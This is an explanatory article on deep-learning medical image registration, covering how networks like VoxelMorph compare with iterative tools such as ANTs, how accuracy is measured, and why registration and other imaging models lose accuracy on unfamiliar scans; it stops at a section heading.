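# Deep-learning medical image registration on unfamiliar images: how it fails and why clinicians should check it

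## What is medical image registration, and how is its accuracy measured?

Medical image registration is the alignment of two medical images so that each point in one corresponds to the same piece of anatomy in the other. Hospitals and research groups use it to compare or combine scans from different days, machines or people, because no two scans show the body in exactly the same position and shape. For decades, registration software computed each alignment from scratch, which could take hours. Since the late 2010s, researchers have also trained neural networks to predict the alignment in one pass, often in under a second. Researchers disagree about how well these networks work on images unlike their training data, and when a network gets an alignment wrong, its output usually doesn't show it.

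Suppose a patient with a pelvic tumour is about to start radiotherapy. The clinical team takes a planning CT (a three-dimensional X-ray scan) and outlines the tumour and the organs that the beam should spare. Three weeks later, the team takes another CT. By then the patient has lost weight, the bladder is fuller, the bowel lies differently and the tumour may have shrunk. To transfer the old outlines to the new scan, the team has to know where each point of the planning CT now lies. Registration software deforms the planning CT, called the moving image, until it matches the later CT, called the fixed image. Both are grids of voxels, the three-dimensional counterpart of pixels, each with one brightness value.

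A rigid registration turns and shifts the moving image as one solid block, so six numbers describe it completely, three for rotation and three for translation. An affine registration adds scaling and shearing, which are also the same for every voxel. Rigid alignment is often enough for two scans of the same head. *A survey on deep learning in medical image registration* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of matching a patient's structural MRI or CT to a PET scan, which shows metabolic activity. Rigid alignment can't follow a bladder as it fills, so that task needs deformable registration, in which each region moves in its own way.

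Deformable registration produces a displacement field, in effect one arrow per voxel. *VoxelMorph* (Balakrishnan, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) used brain scans cropped to 160 by 192 by 224 voxels. A displacement field for one of these scans contains about 6.9 million arrows, or some 20 million numbers, compared with six numbers for a rigid alignment. Each arrow starts at a voxel in the fixed image and points to a location in the moving image. The software reads the brightness at that location, interpolating between the eight nearest voxels because the arrow rarely lands exactly on one, and writes the value into a new image. This warped moving image should look like the fixed one. The same arrows can be used to transfer outlines and landmarks.

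Registration has many other uses. Radiotherapy teams use it to track how organs move, lung specialists to monitor airflow and lung function, and cardiologists to follow the heart muscle through a beat. Neurologists use it to compare a patient's brain scans over months or years and measure shrinkage, and surgeons use it to add maps of brain function to the plan for an operation. Matching a patient's brain to a template of a normal one helps to locate tumours and lesions. Researchers place large numbers of brains in one coordinate system to study populations, and biologists similarly build cell-level atlases of the mouse brain. *Deep Learning in Medical Image Registration* (Jena, Sethi and colleagues, 2024) and *Beyond the LUMIR challenge* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) together describe most of these uses. The first paper adds that failed matches affect diagnosis, treatment planning and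 the monitoring of disease.

### The registration objective

Almost all of this software, old and new, tries to make one quantity small. Write f for the fixed image, m for the moving image and u(p) for the arrow at voxel p, so that the mapping φ sends p to p + u(p). The warped moving image is then m∘φ, and the best mapping is

φ̂ = the φ that minimises D(f, m∘φ) + λ·R(φ)

D measures how different the two images look after warping. The simplest choice is the mean squared difference in brightness, voxel by voxel, which works if a given tissue has about the same brightness in both scans. Local cross-correlation compares the pattern of light and dark inside a small window (9 voxels a side in VoxelMorph), so it tolerates one scan being brighter or lower in contrast than the other. Mutual information measures only how well the brightness in one image predicts the brightness in the other, so it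 can still work when tissue that looks white in one scan looks black in the other.

R penalises rough deformations. Without it, far too many deformations would match the images about equally well. Inside a uniform patch of liver, thousands of voxels have nearly the same brightness, so D is almost equally low whether an arrow points to the right voxel or to one a centimetre away. VoxelMorph's penalty adds up the squared differences between neighbouring arrows. If two neighbours move 3.0 and 3.1 voxels along the same axis, the pair adds 0.01 to the penalty. If one moves 3 voxels forwards and the other 3 backwards, the pair adds 36. The penalty therefore favours fields in which adjacent tissue moves together, as it mostly does in a body. The number λ sets the weight of R relative to D. If λ is very low, the field can become jagged, and if it is very high, the field becomes too stiff to follow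 the anatomy.

Nothing in this formula represents anatomy. The software matches brightness, so organs line up only as far as brightness tells them apart. Jena and colleagues measured this with ANTs, a widely used open-source registration package, on four collections of brain scans. For each scan, they computed how much information a voxel's brightness carries about which brain structure it belongs to, and compared this with how well the structures overlapped after registration. The two had a strong linear correlation of 0.886.

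### Iterative and learned methods

An iterative method treats the arrows as the unknowns. It usually starts with all of them at zero, warps the moving image, computes the objective and its gradient (which shows how to change each arrow to lower the objective), adjusts the arrows slightly and repeats. Many programs first use shrunken, blurry copies of the scans to find the large movements, then refine the result on the full grid. Balakrishnan and colleagues ran SyN, the best-known method in ANTs, at three such scales with up to 201 steps at each. The program repeats the whole process for each new pair of scans.

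A learned method solves for the weights of a neural network. VoxelMorph is the early model of this approach, and *Learn2Reg 2024* (2025), the report on a series of registration competitions, still treats it as the canonical baseline of its type. Its network is a U-Net, which has two halves. The fixed and moving images enter together as two channels of one volume. The first half filters the volume and repeatedly halves its size, down to a sixteenth of the original along each side, so that the deepest layers cover wide regions and can detect large displacements. The second half restores the volume to full size, with shortcuts that bring in fine detail from the first half, and outputs an arrow for every voxel.

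During training, the software warps the moving image with these arrows, computes the objective, and works backwards through the warping step and the network to find how each weight should change. It then adjusts the weights slightly and moves on to another pair. Balakrishnan and colleagues had 3,231 brain scans for training, and their default setting was 150,000 such steps with one pair in each. After training, the weights are fixed, and the network produces a displacement field for a new pair without further optimisation. This is called amortised optimisation, because the optimisation done in training serves all later registrations. An optional step, a form of test-time refinement, starts from the network's output and continues optimising on the new pair. Balakrishnan and colleagues did this for 100 steps, which took about 24 seconds on a graphics processor and raised accuracy a little.

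*3D deformable registration of longitudinal abdominopelvic CT images using unsupervised deep learning* (2020) applied VoxelMorph beyond the brain, to CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis taken on different dates. This is similar to the radiotherapy case above.

Jena and colleagues describe classical and deep-learning registration with a single equation. Both minimise the same objective over a set of image pairs, but classical methods optimise a separate deformation field for each pair, while deep-learning methods optimise one set of network weights shared by all pairs. Sharing weights can help because a network trained on thousands of pairs can't easily fit the noise in any one of them. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that VoxelMorph clearly beat affine alignment even with the regularisation weight λ set to zero. But sharing also makes the quality of a prediction depend on the training set,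 as they note.

### Training on images alone and training with labels

The earliest registration networks learned from example displacement fields, which researchers mostly produced by running an iterative program. This was slow, and as Chen and colleagues observe in their survey, a network that imitates another program may never become better than it. Training on images alone, which most of the field calls unsupervised training, removed the need for such examples because the objective measures how good a prediction is.

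Training can also use anatomical labels. A label map, produced by an expert or by segmentation software, assigns each voxel to a structure such as the left hippocampus or the right ventricle. VoxelMorph's second training scheme adds a term to the objective that rewards overlap between matching structures after warping. The labels are needed only during training, so the trained network can register a new pair from the two images alone. This is an advantage over iterative methods, which can use labels only if someone supplies them for the pair being registered.

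It is less clear how much training on images alone improves accuracy. Jena and colleagues found no gain when they compared five iterative methods with several networks on OASIS, a public set of brain MRI scans. The best iterative method and the best unsupervised network were statistically indistinguishable (p = 0.161), the iterative methods won most of the other pairings, and the networks did no better on the scans they had trained on than on new ones. They think the real benefit of learning comes from labels. Results from LUMIR, a public competition in brain registration with 3,384 unlabelled training scans, suggest otherwise. Chen and colleagues report that learned methods took all of the top ten places for accuracy on test scans of the same kind. The LUMIR organisers withheld labels because training on them can push a network to maximise overlap even when the resulting deformation is less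 plausible. The disagreement may come partly from the size of the training set (Jena and colleagues used 364 scans) and newer network designs, and partly from how carefully each team tuned the iterative programs. In the papers they examined, Jena and colleagues found that the reported scores for iterative baselines were lower than the ones they got themselves with recommended settings.

### What the network gains in speed

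In 2018, speed was the obvious attraction of deep-learning registration. VoxelMorph took 0.45 seconds on a graphics processor, while ANTs took two and a half hours on an ordinary processor. Part of the difference came from the hardware, because ANTs had no public version for graphics processors. Iterative methods have since begun to use them too. *FireANTs* (Jena, Chaudhari and Gee, 2024) presents an iterative program that registers a pair of brain scans in about one second. The table lists the timings from that paper alongside those from VoxelMorph and LUMIR. VFA (Vector Field Attention) is a newer network that extracts features from both images and finds the best match in the moving image for each location in the fixed one.

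| Timings from | Processor | Iterative methods | Learned methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balakrishnan and colleagues | Ordinary (CPU) | ANTs 9,059 s; NiftyReg 2,347 s | VoxelMorph 57 s |
| Balakrishnan and colleagues | Graphics (GPU) | No version available | VoxelMorph 0.45 s |
| Jena and colleagues | Ordinary (CPU) | ANTs 131–484 s; FireANTs 47–154 s | – |
| Jena and colleagues | Graphics (GPU) | FireANTs 0.75–1.22 s | Most slower than FireANTs |
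| Chen and colleagues | Ordinary (CPU) | ANTs 989 s; FireANTs 61–2,289 s, depending on mode | VoxelMorph 4 s; VFA 14 s |

Times can be compared only within a row, because the rows come from different machines and settings. This is why ANTs alone ranges from about two minutes to two and a half hours. The FireANTs figures also come from its own developers. Still, the results are fairly consistent. A network is still much faster than an iterative method without a graphics processor, but with one, both finish in seconds, and the remaining difference is unlikely to matter in any clinic. Iterative methods may now have the advantage in memory, since FireANTs needs up to ten times less than the networks its developers tested.

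### MRI contrasts, modality and resolution

Most of the experiments on unfamiliar images use brain MRI, and two MRI scans of the same head can look different. MRI is one modality, or type of imaging, as are CT, PET and ultrasound. The MRI operator chooses a sequence of radio pulses and magnetic fields, which determines the contrast, meaning which tissues appear bright and which dark. Unlike CT values, MRI brightness has no fixed physical scale, and the same tissue can be white in one scan and nearly black in another.

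Jena, Chaudhari and Gee (2025), in *The LUMirage*, describe what each of the common contrasts is good for:

- T1-weighted scans separate grey matter from white matter very well, which makes them the usual choice for measuring anatomy. They are less sensitive to many kinds of disease.
- T2-weighted scans bring out fluid, including the cerebrospinal fluid around the brain, and lesions in the white matter.
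- FLAIR scans resemble T2-weighted ones but suppress the signal from cerebrospinal fluid, so that lesions, tumours and strokes stand out against a more even background.
- T2*-weighted scans (pronounced "T2 star") respond to small magnetic disturbances and so reveal bleeding and deposits of iron.

The border between grey and white matter is often faint in scans that aren't T1-weighted, so any registration method has less information to work with. Large public training sets for brain registration, including VoxelMorph's and LUMIR's, consist mostly of T1-weighted scans.

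Registering scans with an unfamiliar contrast is different from registering two scans whose contrasts differ. In the first case, both scans have the same contrast, but the network never saw it in training, as when a network trained only on T1-weighted scans registers one T2-weighted scan to another. In the second, called multimodal registration, one scan might be T1-weighted and the other T2-weighted. This is hard for an iterative method too, unless its D term can handle the mismatch. LUMIR's claims about unseen contrasts are about pairs with matching contrast. The distinction can be unclear even when both scans are T1-weighted. The MP-RAGE and MP2RAGE sequences both produce T1-weighted scans, but Jena and colleagues found their brightness distributions so different that they treated a mixed pair as multimodal.

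Scanners also differ in magnet strength. LUMIR's training scans came from 1.5-tesla and 3-tesla machines, while one of its test collections came from a 9.4-tesla research scanner.

Resolution is the size of a voxel. Researchers often resample brain scans to voxels that are 1 mm cubes. A scan with 0.6 mm cubes has about 4.6 times as many voxels for the same head, so a network needs correspondingly more memory. Voxels aren't always cubes. T2*-weighted and FLAIR scans often consist of thick slices, with fine detail within each slice but little between slices. Resampling such a scan to 1 mm makes its voxels cubes but can't restore detail the scanner never recorded.

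Most pipelines also preprocess the images before registration. In LUMIR, this meant removing the skull from each image, affinely aligning each brain to a standard template at 1 mm, and normalising the brightness. Networks usually depend on such steps. VoxelMorph, for example, is designed for images that have already been affinely aligned, so that only local differences remain.

### Measuring accuracy

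Nobody knows the true displacement field between two real scans. Many different fields produce warped images that look alike, as Balakrishnan and colleagues point out, so a close visual match doesn't show that the field is correct. Researchers instead mark anatomy in both scans and test whether the marks coincide after registration.

The most common test is the Dice score. Take a structure A in the fixed image and the same structure B from the moving image after warping. Then

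Dice = 2 × (voxels that A and B share) ÷ (voxels in A + voxels in B)

If A and B have 1,000 voxels each and share 800, the score is 2 × 800 ÷ 2,000 = 0.8. A score of 1 means complete overlap and 0 means none. The same error lowers the score more for small structures. With 1 mm voxels, shifting a cube 10 voxels wide by 2 mm along one side leaves 800 of its 1,000 voxels overlapping, which gives 0.8. The same shift gives 0.93 for a cube 30 voxels wide.

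Papers usually report the Dice score averaged over many structures and many image pairs. In the main VoxelMorph experiment, affine alignment alone gave 0.584, the older iterative programs ANTs and NiftyReg gave 0.749 and 0.755, and VoxelMorph gave 0.753. These results are the basis for the claim that the network matched the older programs on familiar images. Even a poor deformable registration starts from the 0.584 that affine alignment achieves, so the other scores should be read against that value. The choice of labels also affects the score. In *The LUMirage*, one iterative method, tested on the same set of T1-weighted image pairs, scored 0.729 with labels for 133 brain structures, 0.836 with a moderate number and 0.872 with only six. Dice scores from papers with different label sets are therefore not comparable.

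The Hausdorff distance measures the worst disagreement between two outlines. It is the largest distance from any point on either outline to the nearest point on the other. A single stray voxel can greatly inflate it, so most researchers use the 95th percentile of these distances instead, called HD95. HD95 detects local errors, such as one corner of an organ being far out of place, that barely change the Dice score of a large structure.

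Target registration error uses landmarks rather than outlines. An expert marks matching landmarks in both scans, and the error is the average distance in millimetres between each landmark in the fixed image and its partner after warping. For LUMIR, a neurologist and two radiologists marked landmarks on 110 test scans, and another 20 test scans came from a dataset that already had 32 landmarks per scan. The ten best methods had average errors between 3.00 and 3.15 mm and Dice scores between 0.76 and 0.79. Because a good average can hide poor results on some scans, Chen and colleagues also report a version of each measure that concentrates on the harder cases, DSC30 and TRE30.

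Folding is a fault in the displacement field itself. If the field sends neighbouring points at positions 10 and 11 along a line of tissue to 13 and 12, they have swapped places, and the tissue between them has turned inside out. In three dimensions, the Jacobian determinant is the test for folding. The Jacobian at each voxel is a 3 × 3 table of how fast the mapped position changes along each axis, and its determinant is the factor by which the local volume changes. A value of 1 means no change, 2 means that the tissue has doubled in volume and 0.5 that it has halved. A value of zero or below means that the mapping is no longer one-to-one around that voxel and there is a fold, as Kebriti (2025) explains in *FractMorph*. A smooth mapping with a smooth inverse has no folds anywhere and is called a diffeomorphism.

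To measure folding, software counts the voxels whose determinant is zero or negative. In the VoxelMorph experiment, these made up 0.14% of brain voxels for ANTs, 0.60% for NiftyReg and 0.37% for VoxelMorph with cross-correlation, so folds are not unique to networks. The count depends on how the software estimates the rates of change. A common method takes half the difference between the new positions of a voxel's two neighbours and ignores the position of the voxel itself. If only the point at 11 moves, to 12.5, it passes its neighbour at 12 and creates a fold. The method gives 1.75, 1 and 0.25 at positions 10, 11 and 12, which are all positive, so it misses the fold. *On Finite Difference Jacobian Computation in Deformable Image Registration* (2022) proposes measuring the volume of folded space instead. This is called the non-diffeomorphic volume, and LUMIR reports it as a percentage of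 brain volume.

A registration without folds can still be inaccurate. For example, a deformation field of zeros has no folds but does nothing to align the images. Dice, HD95 and target registration error do measure accuracy, but within limits, since a high overlap can coexist with an implausible deformation. They also require a person or software to have marked the anatomy in both scans. Benchmark organisers arrange this in advance, but a clinic with two new scans of a patient usually has no such marks.

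## Why would a trained network fail on images unlike those it learned from?

Distribution shift is a systematic difference between the images a model was trained on and the images it later processes. In registration, the two may differ in contrast, scanner, voxel size, preprocessing, organ or type of patient. Hoffmann, Hoopes and colleagues (2023) warn in *Anatomy-aware and acquisition-agnostic joint registration with SynthMorph* that a difference as small as a change in noise or smoothness can make a network less accurate, even if the contrast is similar to that of its training scans.

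Training searches for the weights that give the lowest average objective over the training pairs. With enough pairs, a low average is good evidence that the network will also do well on new pairs of the same kind, but little evidence of how it will do on other kinds. Jena and colleagues point out in *The LUMirage* that statistical learning theory assumes training and test data come from the same distribution, so its guarantees don't extend to data from a different one.

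A trained network can fail on unfamiliar images because many different rules can fit the same training data. In a T1-weighted scan, the white matter beneath the cortex is brighter than the grey matter of the cortex. A network could locate the border between them by treating white matter as the brighter side or as the inner side. If every training scan is T1-weighted, both rules give the same training error. On a T2-weighted scan, where white matter is darker than grey matter, only the second rule works, and the training error doesn't show which one the network has learned.

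### Early layers tuned to one appearance

The first layers of a typical registration network consist of small filters. Each filter multiplies the brightness values in a small block of voxels by a set of weights and adds up the results. A very simple filter subtracts each voxel's brightness from that of its neighbour further in, so it responds to edges. The brightness values in this table are invented, but their order is typical of the two contrasts.

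| | Fluid | Grey matter | White matter | Step from fluid to grey | Step from grey to white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1-weighted | 20 | 55 | 80 | +35 | +25 |
| T2-weighted | 95 | 60 | 40 | −35 | −20 |

From the fluid around the brain to the grey matter and then the white matter, brightness rises at both borders in the T1-weighted scan and falls at both in the T2-weighted scan. At the border between grey and white matter, the filter gives +25 in the T1-weighted scan and −20 in the T2-weighted scan. Many networks then set negative values to zero, an operation called ReLU, which removes the filter's response to this border in the T2-weighted scan. A filter with the opposite weights would respond there, but in the T1-weighted training scans it responded where brightness fell, for example on the way out of the white matter. The later layers have weights suited to the pattern of responses from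 the training scans, and the T2-weighted scan gives them a different pattern.

An iterative method doesn't have this problem with two T2-weighted scans, because it compares one scan directly with the other. White matter at 40 matches white matter at 40 just as well as 80 matches 80. Jena, Chaudhari and Gee (2024), in *Deep Implicit Optimization enables Robust Learnable Features for Deformable Image Registration*, work out a more general case. Suppose that the brightness I of both scans changes to s·I + b, as can happen with MRI. The squared difference at each voxel becomes

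(s·f + b − s·(m∘φ) − b)² = s²·(f − m∘φ)²

The constant b cancels and s² only rescales D, so the same φ still minimises D. The balance between D and R shifts, however, unless the user changes λ or normalises the brightness first. Local cross-correlation even tolerates scaling that varies across the image, such as the shading caused by an MRI coil.

A convolutional network has no such tolerance built in. The same paper considers one that uses ReLU and has negligible bias terms, which are the constants added in each layer. If the brightness of both scans doubles, every arrow in the output doubles in length, so a correct displacement of 4 mm becomes an incorrect one of 8 mm although the anatomy hasn't moved. Most real networks have bias terms and most pipelines normalise brightness, so the effect should usually be milder. But rescaling the brightness can't correct an edge whose light and dark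 sides have swapped. Training with cross-correlation doesn't give the network its tolerance either, because D is used only to adjust the weights during training, not when the network registers a new pair.

Some of the evidence that early layers are the weak point comes from segmentation, in which a network outlines structures in a single image. In *First U-Net Layers Contain More Domain Specific Information Than The Last Ones* (2020), further training on the new kind of image helped more when it changed the first layers of a U-Net than when it changed the last. With few labelled images, retraining the first layers even worked better than retraining the whole network. These results were surprising because researchers had commonly retrained the last layers. According to *Rethinking U-net Skip Connections for Biomedical Image Segmentation* (2024), they assumed that early layers extract edges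 and textures found in any image.

If early layers adapt to one appearance, varying the appearance during training should help. *Zero-shot Multi-Contrast Brain MRI Registration by Intensity Randomizing T1-weighted MRI (LUMIR25)* (2026) describes a network trained on T1-weighted scans with randomised brightness. The network reached a Dice score of 0.724 on T1–T2 pairs, compared with 0.782 on familiar ones.

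### Fixed spatial context

A convolutional filter covers a fixed number of voxels, whatever their size in millimetres. Suppose a network combines information from a window 32 voxels wide around each point. With 1 mm voxels, the window extends 16 mm in each direction. If a structure is 12 mm out of place, its match is 12 voxels away, inside the window.

Suppose both scans have 0.5 mm voxels. The window now extends only 8 mm in each direction. The same 12 mm misalignment is 24 voxels, so the match lies outside the window. A wider window would include it, but the network would still have to output arrows of 24 voxels where it had learned to output 12. The anatomy also covers more voxels in the filters' input. A strip of cortex 3 mm thick now spans six voxels instead of three.

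The wider windows of a U-Net's deeper layers shrink in the same proportion. One voxel in VoxelMorph's deepest layer spans 16 mm at the usual resolution and 8 mm at the finer one. Thick slices stretch the distance a filter covers in one direction only. If voxels measure 1 mm within a slice and the slices are 5 mm thick, a filter three voxels wide covers 3 mm within the slice and 15 mm across slices.

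Chen and colleagues, who organised LUMIR, give much the same explanation. They expect a change in resolution to degrade performance substantially, even when the anatomy is similar, because it alters the context available to the filters, the apparent size of the anatomy and the proportion of brain to background. The amount of background can matter by itself. In *The LUMirage*, VFA did much better after Jena and colleagues cropped the scans to the dimensions it was trained on.

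Iterative methods also work on a grid of voxels, but they haven't been trained on a particular spacing. To capture a large displacement in a fine scan, a user can start from a copy that has been shrunk more. Shrinking the 0.5 mm scan fourfold makes its voxels 2 mm wide, so the 12 mm misalignment spans only six voxels. Resampling the scans to 1 mm avoids much of the problem for a network too, but loses the extra detail.

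### No feedback from the new pair

An iterative method measures the remaining mismatch between the images after each step and uses it to calculate the next. Suppose that brightness rises by 10 units per millimetre across a blurred border and that the correct arrow there is 12 mm long. If the current arrow is 7 mm long, the warped image is 50 units too dark at that voxel. The gradient of D isn't zero, so the next step lengthens the arrow. If each step removes a fifth of the remaining error, the error falls from 5 mm to 4 mm, then to 3.2 mm, and to about 0.5 mm after ten steps.

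If a network predicts 7 mm for the same voxel, the arrow stays at 7 mm, because a single pass from images to arrows does not compute D for the finished field and act on the result.

In their paper on implicit optimisation, Jena and colleagues argue against networks that predict the field directly. Their main theoretical argument is that nothing in such a network ensures that the predicted field brings matching features together. On unfamiliar images, they argue, the field need not be even a local minimum of any objective. An iterative solver that has converged at least reaches a point where small changes no longer reduce the objective.

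That guarantee is weaker than it may seem, because the minimum depends on D. In the uniform patch of liver from the previous section, an arrow can be a centimetre out and barely affect the objective. A network can also predict a good field without any feedback, as many do on familiar scans. The argument shows only that a network cannot correct its own errors.

*A thorough review on Deep Learning approaches to 2D-to-3D Registration* (2026) describes networks that restore the feedback by correcting their previous estimate at each pass. In LUMIR, Chen and colleagues found that entries that refined the alignment over several steps tended to do about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar scans, but they had no controlled comparison to show whether the refinement was the cause.

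### Learned expectations about deformations

A network also learns which deformations are common in its training set. This can help in the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain, where brightness is nearly uniform and gives almost no information about where each arrow should point. The network can fill in arrows similar to those that worked for other brains. But if the ventricle walls never had to move more than 5 mm in training, the network was never trained to make the 15 mm shift that a patient with greatly enlarged ventricles might need.

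Iterative methods also rely on assumptions, expressed in R, which favours smooth fields. These are much more general than the ones a network learns, and the user can change them for the pair at hand by adjusting λ. In most networks, λ is fixed after training. HyperMorph, a variant of VoxelMorph, takes λ as an input, so the user can still adjust it, but only for the type of penalty used in training. When Jena and colleagues raised λ in HyperMorph, the field's roughness fell steadily on measures similar to the training penalty, but two other measures, one of which tracks changes in local volume, showed no steady trend.

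Jena and colleagues found that networks trained with anatomical labels did worse on unfamiliar brain scans than networks trained on images alone, even though labels teach a network about structures as well as brightness. They cite an earlier group with similar results. Perhaps the labels teach a network more about the particular brains and labelling rules in the training set. The experiment can't show that learned deformations were responsible, because the new scans also came from different scanners and had different voxel sizes and preprocessing. Of the mechanisms discussed here, this one has the least direct evidence.

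### How iterative methods fail

Iterative methods can also fail on unfamiliar images, most obviously when they use the wrong similarity measure. In the table of brightness values above, white matter is 80 in the T1-weighted scan and 40 in the T2-weighted scan, where the closest value to 80 is fluid, at 95. The squared difference is 225 for fluid and 1,600 for white matter, so software that minimises it will tend to move fluid onto white matter. Jena and colleagues say that iterative solvers fail catastrophically in this situation. To register MP-RAGE scans to MP2RAGE scans, they switched FireANTs to MIND, a measure based on the pattern around each voxel. They couldn't do the same for VFA, which accepts only brightness values.

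A poor starting position can be just as damaging, since the gradient only shows which small changes would help. Jena, Chaudhari and Gee showed this in their implicit-optimisation paper with pairs of almost empty images, 128 pixels a side, each containing one square 32 pixels wide. The squares overlapped in half of the pairs. In the other half they did not, so moving a square slightly made no difference to the mismatch, the gradient was zero, and ordinary iterative methods could not align the squares. A trained network solved the problem by converting each image into smoother feature images. An iterative solver that worked on these achieved more than 99% overlap, whether or not the squares had overlapped at the start. Conventional software often avoids the problem by first aligning the centres of the two objects.

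Real scans also contain tissue that misleads the solver. Hoffmann and colleagues note that the neck and tongue can confuse a rigid registration of the brain because they move separately from it. *What neurosurgeons need to see* (2026) describes aligning MRI from before a brain operation with ultrasound taken during it. NiftyReg wrongly rotated some patients' scans by 25 degrees unless the researchers first masked the MRI to the region covered by the ultrasound.

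In each of these cases, the user can choose another measure, starting position or mask and run the program again. This takes time and skill, which Hoffmann and colleagues count among the reasons for developing networks, but it requires no new training data. Chen and colleagues agree that careful tuning can often restore an iterative method's performance on unfamiliar images. With a trained network, the main options are to match the preprocessing used in training, refine the result at test time or retrain. These differences do not show which kind of method is more accurate on a given set of scans. In LUMIR, learned methods won most of the tests on unfamiliar data, though *The LUMirage* disputes this result.

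### The case for domain-shift immunity

In contrast, Shao and Joshi (2025) argue in *Domain-Shift Immunity in Deep Deformable Registration via Local Feature Representations* that registration networks are inherently robust to domain shift. In their account, a registration network relies on local features such as edges and textures, which exist in every kind of image, whereas an object-recognition network depends on the overall appearance of objects. Chen and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the LUMIR results. They also point to the variety of the training scans, which came from more than 60 imaging centres, but they tested neither explanation.

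Shao and Joshi define "immunity" as remaining functional in any domain, that is, still producing meaningful and anatomically plausible deformations, even though accuracy may differ between domains. They point out that the accuracy of SyN, the iterative method, also varies, and this isn't taken to mean that SyN has stopped working.

One study trained several types of network on pairs of two-dimensional images of random coloured regions, 224 pixels a side. In each pair, the fixed image was the original and the moving image was a copy warped by a random smooth deformation. The study then tested the networks, without retraining, on chest X-rays and photographs of natural scenes and faces, all warped in the same way. It measured success by the correlation in brightness between the fixed image and the moving image after registration.

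A U-Net scored higher than SyN on random shapes (0.98 vs. 0.92), faces (0.96 vs. 0.89), natural scenes (0.93 vs. 0.82) and X-rays (0.96 vs. 0.86). Other network designs, including VoxelMorph, had scores similar to the U-Net's. Folding affected at most about 1.2% of pixels with the networks and none with SyN, so some of the networks' advantage may come from a looser constraint on the deformation.

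To find the cause, Shao and Joshi built UniReg. It passes images through filters taken from a network trained on ordinary photographs, with the filters' weights frozen. A U-Net then predicts arrows from the filters' output, without receiving the raw image. UniReg matched the ordinary U-Net almost exactly, which shows that local features are enough for the task, although an ordinary network could also be using other information.

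The results were very different when the two images in a pair looked different. The table gives the mutual information between the images after registration, where higher is better, with the percentage of folded pixels in brackets. Before registration, the mutual information was 1.17 for recoloured shapes, 0.80 for recoloured faces and 0.51 for T1–T2 brain slices.

| Training pairs | Network | Recoloured shapes | Recoloured faces | T1–T2 brain slices |
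|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, same appearance | U-Net | 0.89 (21.2%) | 0.99 (1.6%) | 0.67 (6.5%) |
| Shapes, same appearance | UniReg | 0.87 (24.6%) | 1.05 (1.6%) | 0.69 (8.5%) |
| Shapes, randomly recoloured | U-Net | 1.74 (0.6%) | 1.10 (0.1%) | 0.65 (0.2%) |
| Shapes, randomly recoloured | UniReg | 1.69 (0.5%) | 1.05 (0.1%) | 0.66 (<0.1%) |
| Faces, mildly recoloured | U-Net | 0.84 (23.0%) | 1.28 (0.4%) | 0.76 (7.8%) |
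| Faces, mildly recoloured | UniReg, filters frozen | 1.78 (0.7%) | 0.99 (0.1%) | 0.63 (<0.1%) |
| Faces, mildly recoloured | UniReg, filters retrained | 1.18 (13.6%) | 0.82 (0.1%) | 0.52 (4.1%) |

Both networks were trained on pairs with the same appearance. When tested on recoloured shapes, they made the shapes less similar than they were at the start and folded more than a fifth of the image. Such a deformation field is neither smooth nor plausible, so the networks failed by Shao and Joshi's definition. Training on randomly recoloured shapes fixed the problem.

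The last two rows contain the best evidence about early layers. UniReg still worked on the other images when it was trained on the mildly recoloured faces with its filters frozen. When Shao and Joshi let the filters adapt to the faces, it failed on all three types of pair. This difference supports their conclusion that narrow training data spoils the early layers. Even with frozen filters, though, UniReg failed after training on shapes with the same appearance, which Shao and Joshi attribute to overfitting in the part that predicts the arrows.

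The published version, *Understanding Domain-Shift Immunity in Deep Deformable Registration* (2026), claims more cautiously that immunity is inherent when researchers train the network "with a robust pipeline". It states that image pairs with different appearances require retraining, and omits the results from networks that weren't retrained.

The claim of "immunity" conflicts less with the other evidence than it appears to. A network whose overlap drops sharply on T2-weighted scans, as Jena and colleagues report for VFA, could still count as functional under Shao and Joshi's definition. That would not reassure a clinician who needs an outline to be accurate to within a few millimetres. The training data also differ, because a network trained only on T1-weighted brains can learn that white matter is bright, which it would not learn from random shapes.

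The experiments leave most of the other mechanisms untested. The main tests used two-dimensional images, and each moving image was a warped and sometimes recoloured copy of the fixed one, so no pair contained real differences between two people's anatomy. The test and training deformations came from the same generator, so Shao and Joshi couldn't observe what happens when the required deformation is unfamiliar. They also didn't vary the voxel size. Although they knew the true deformation for each pair they had warped, they reported how similar the images looked instead of how far the arrows were from the truth. Similarity can be misleading, since the network with the highest similarity in the T1–T2 column folded 7.8% of the image.

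The sharpest disagreement is over whether learned methods are inherently robust. Chen and colleagues, whose own results favour these methods, say they are not. They say the good performance in LUMIR depends on preprocessing the new scans in the same way as the training scans.

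## How often do medical imaging models lose accuracy on data from elsewhere?

Researchers have studied distribution shift longest in classification, where a network predicts whether an image shows a disease, and in segmentation. They usually test a trained network twice, once on new patients from the hospitals that supplied the training data (internal validation) and once on patients from elsewhere (external validation). Most networks do worse in external validation. The loss is usually a few percentage points, but some networks lose much more and some lose nothing.

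Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, knew of no earlier test of this kind in radiology. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. They scored each network by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia above a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

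| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The NIH and Mount Sinai networks each did worse on the other hospital's X-rays than on X-rays from their own, and the network trained on both did worse on X-rays from Indiana. The two single-hospital networks also scored lower on the Indiana X-rays than on their own hospital's, but only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, too few to rule out chance as the reason for those two drops.

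AlBadawy and colleagues (2018), in *Deep learning for segmentation of brain tumors*, found a similar loss in segmentation. They compared networks' outlines with manual ones on MRI scans of 44 patients from two institutions, all with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. For patients at one institution, the average Dice score was 0.72 when the network had trained on other patients from the same institution and 0.68 when it had trained on those from the other. At the second institution, the scores were 0.76 and 0.59. The study didn't establish the cause. Networks trained on so few patients had little variety to learn from, so a larger training set might have reduced the loss.

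### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

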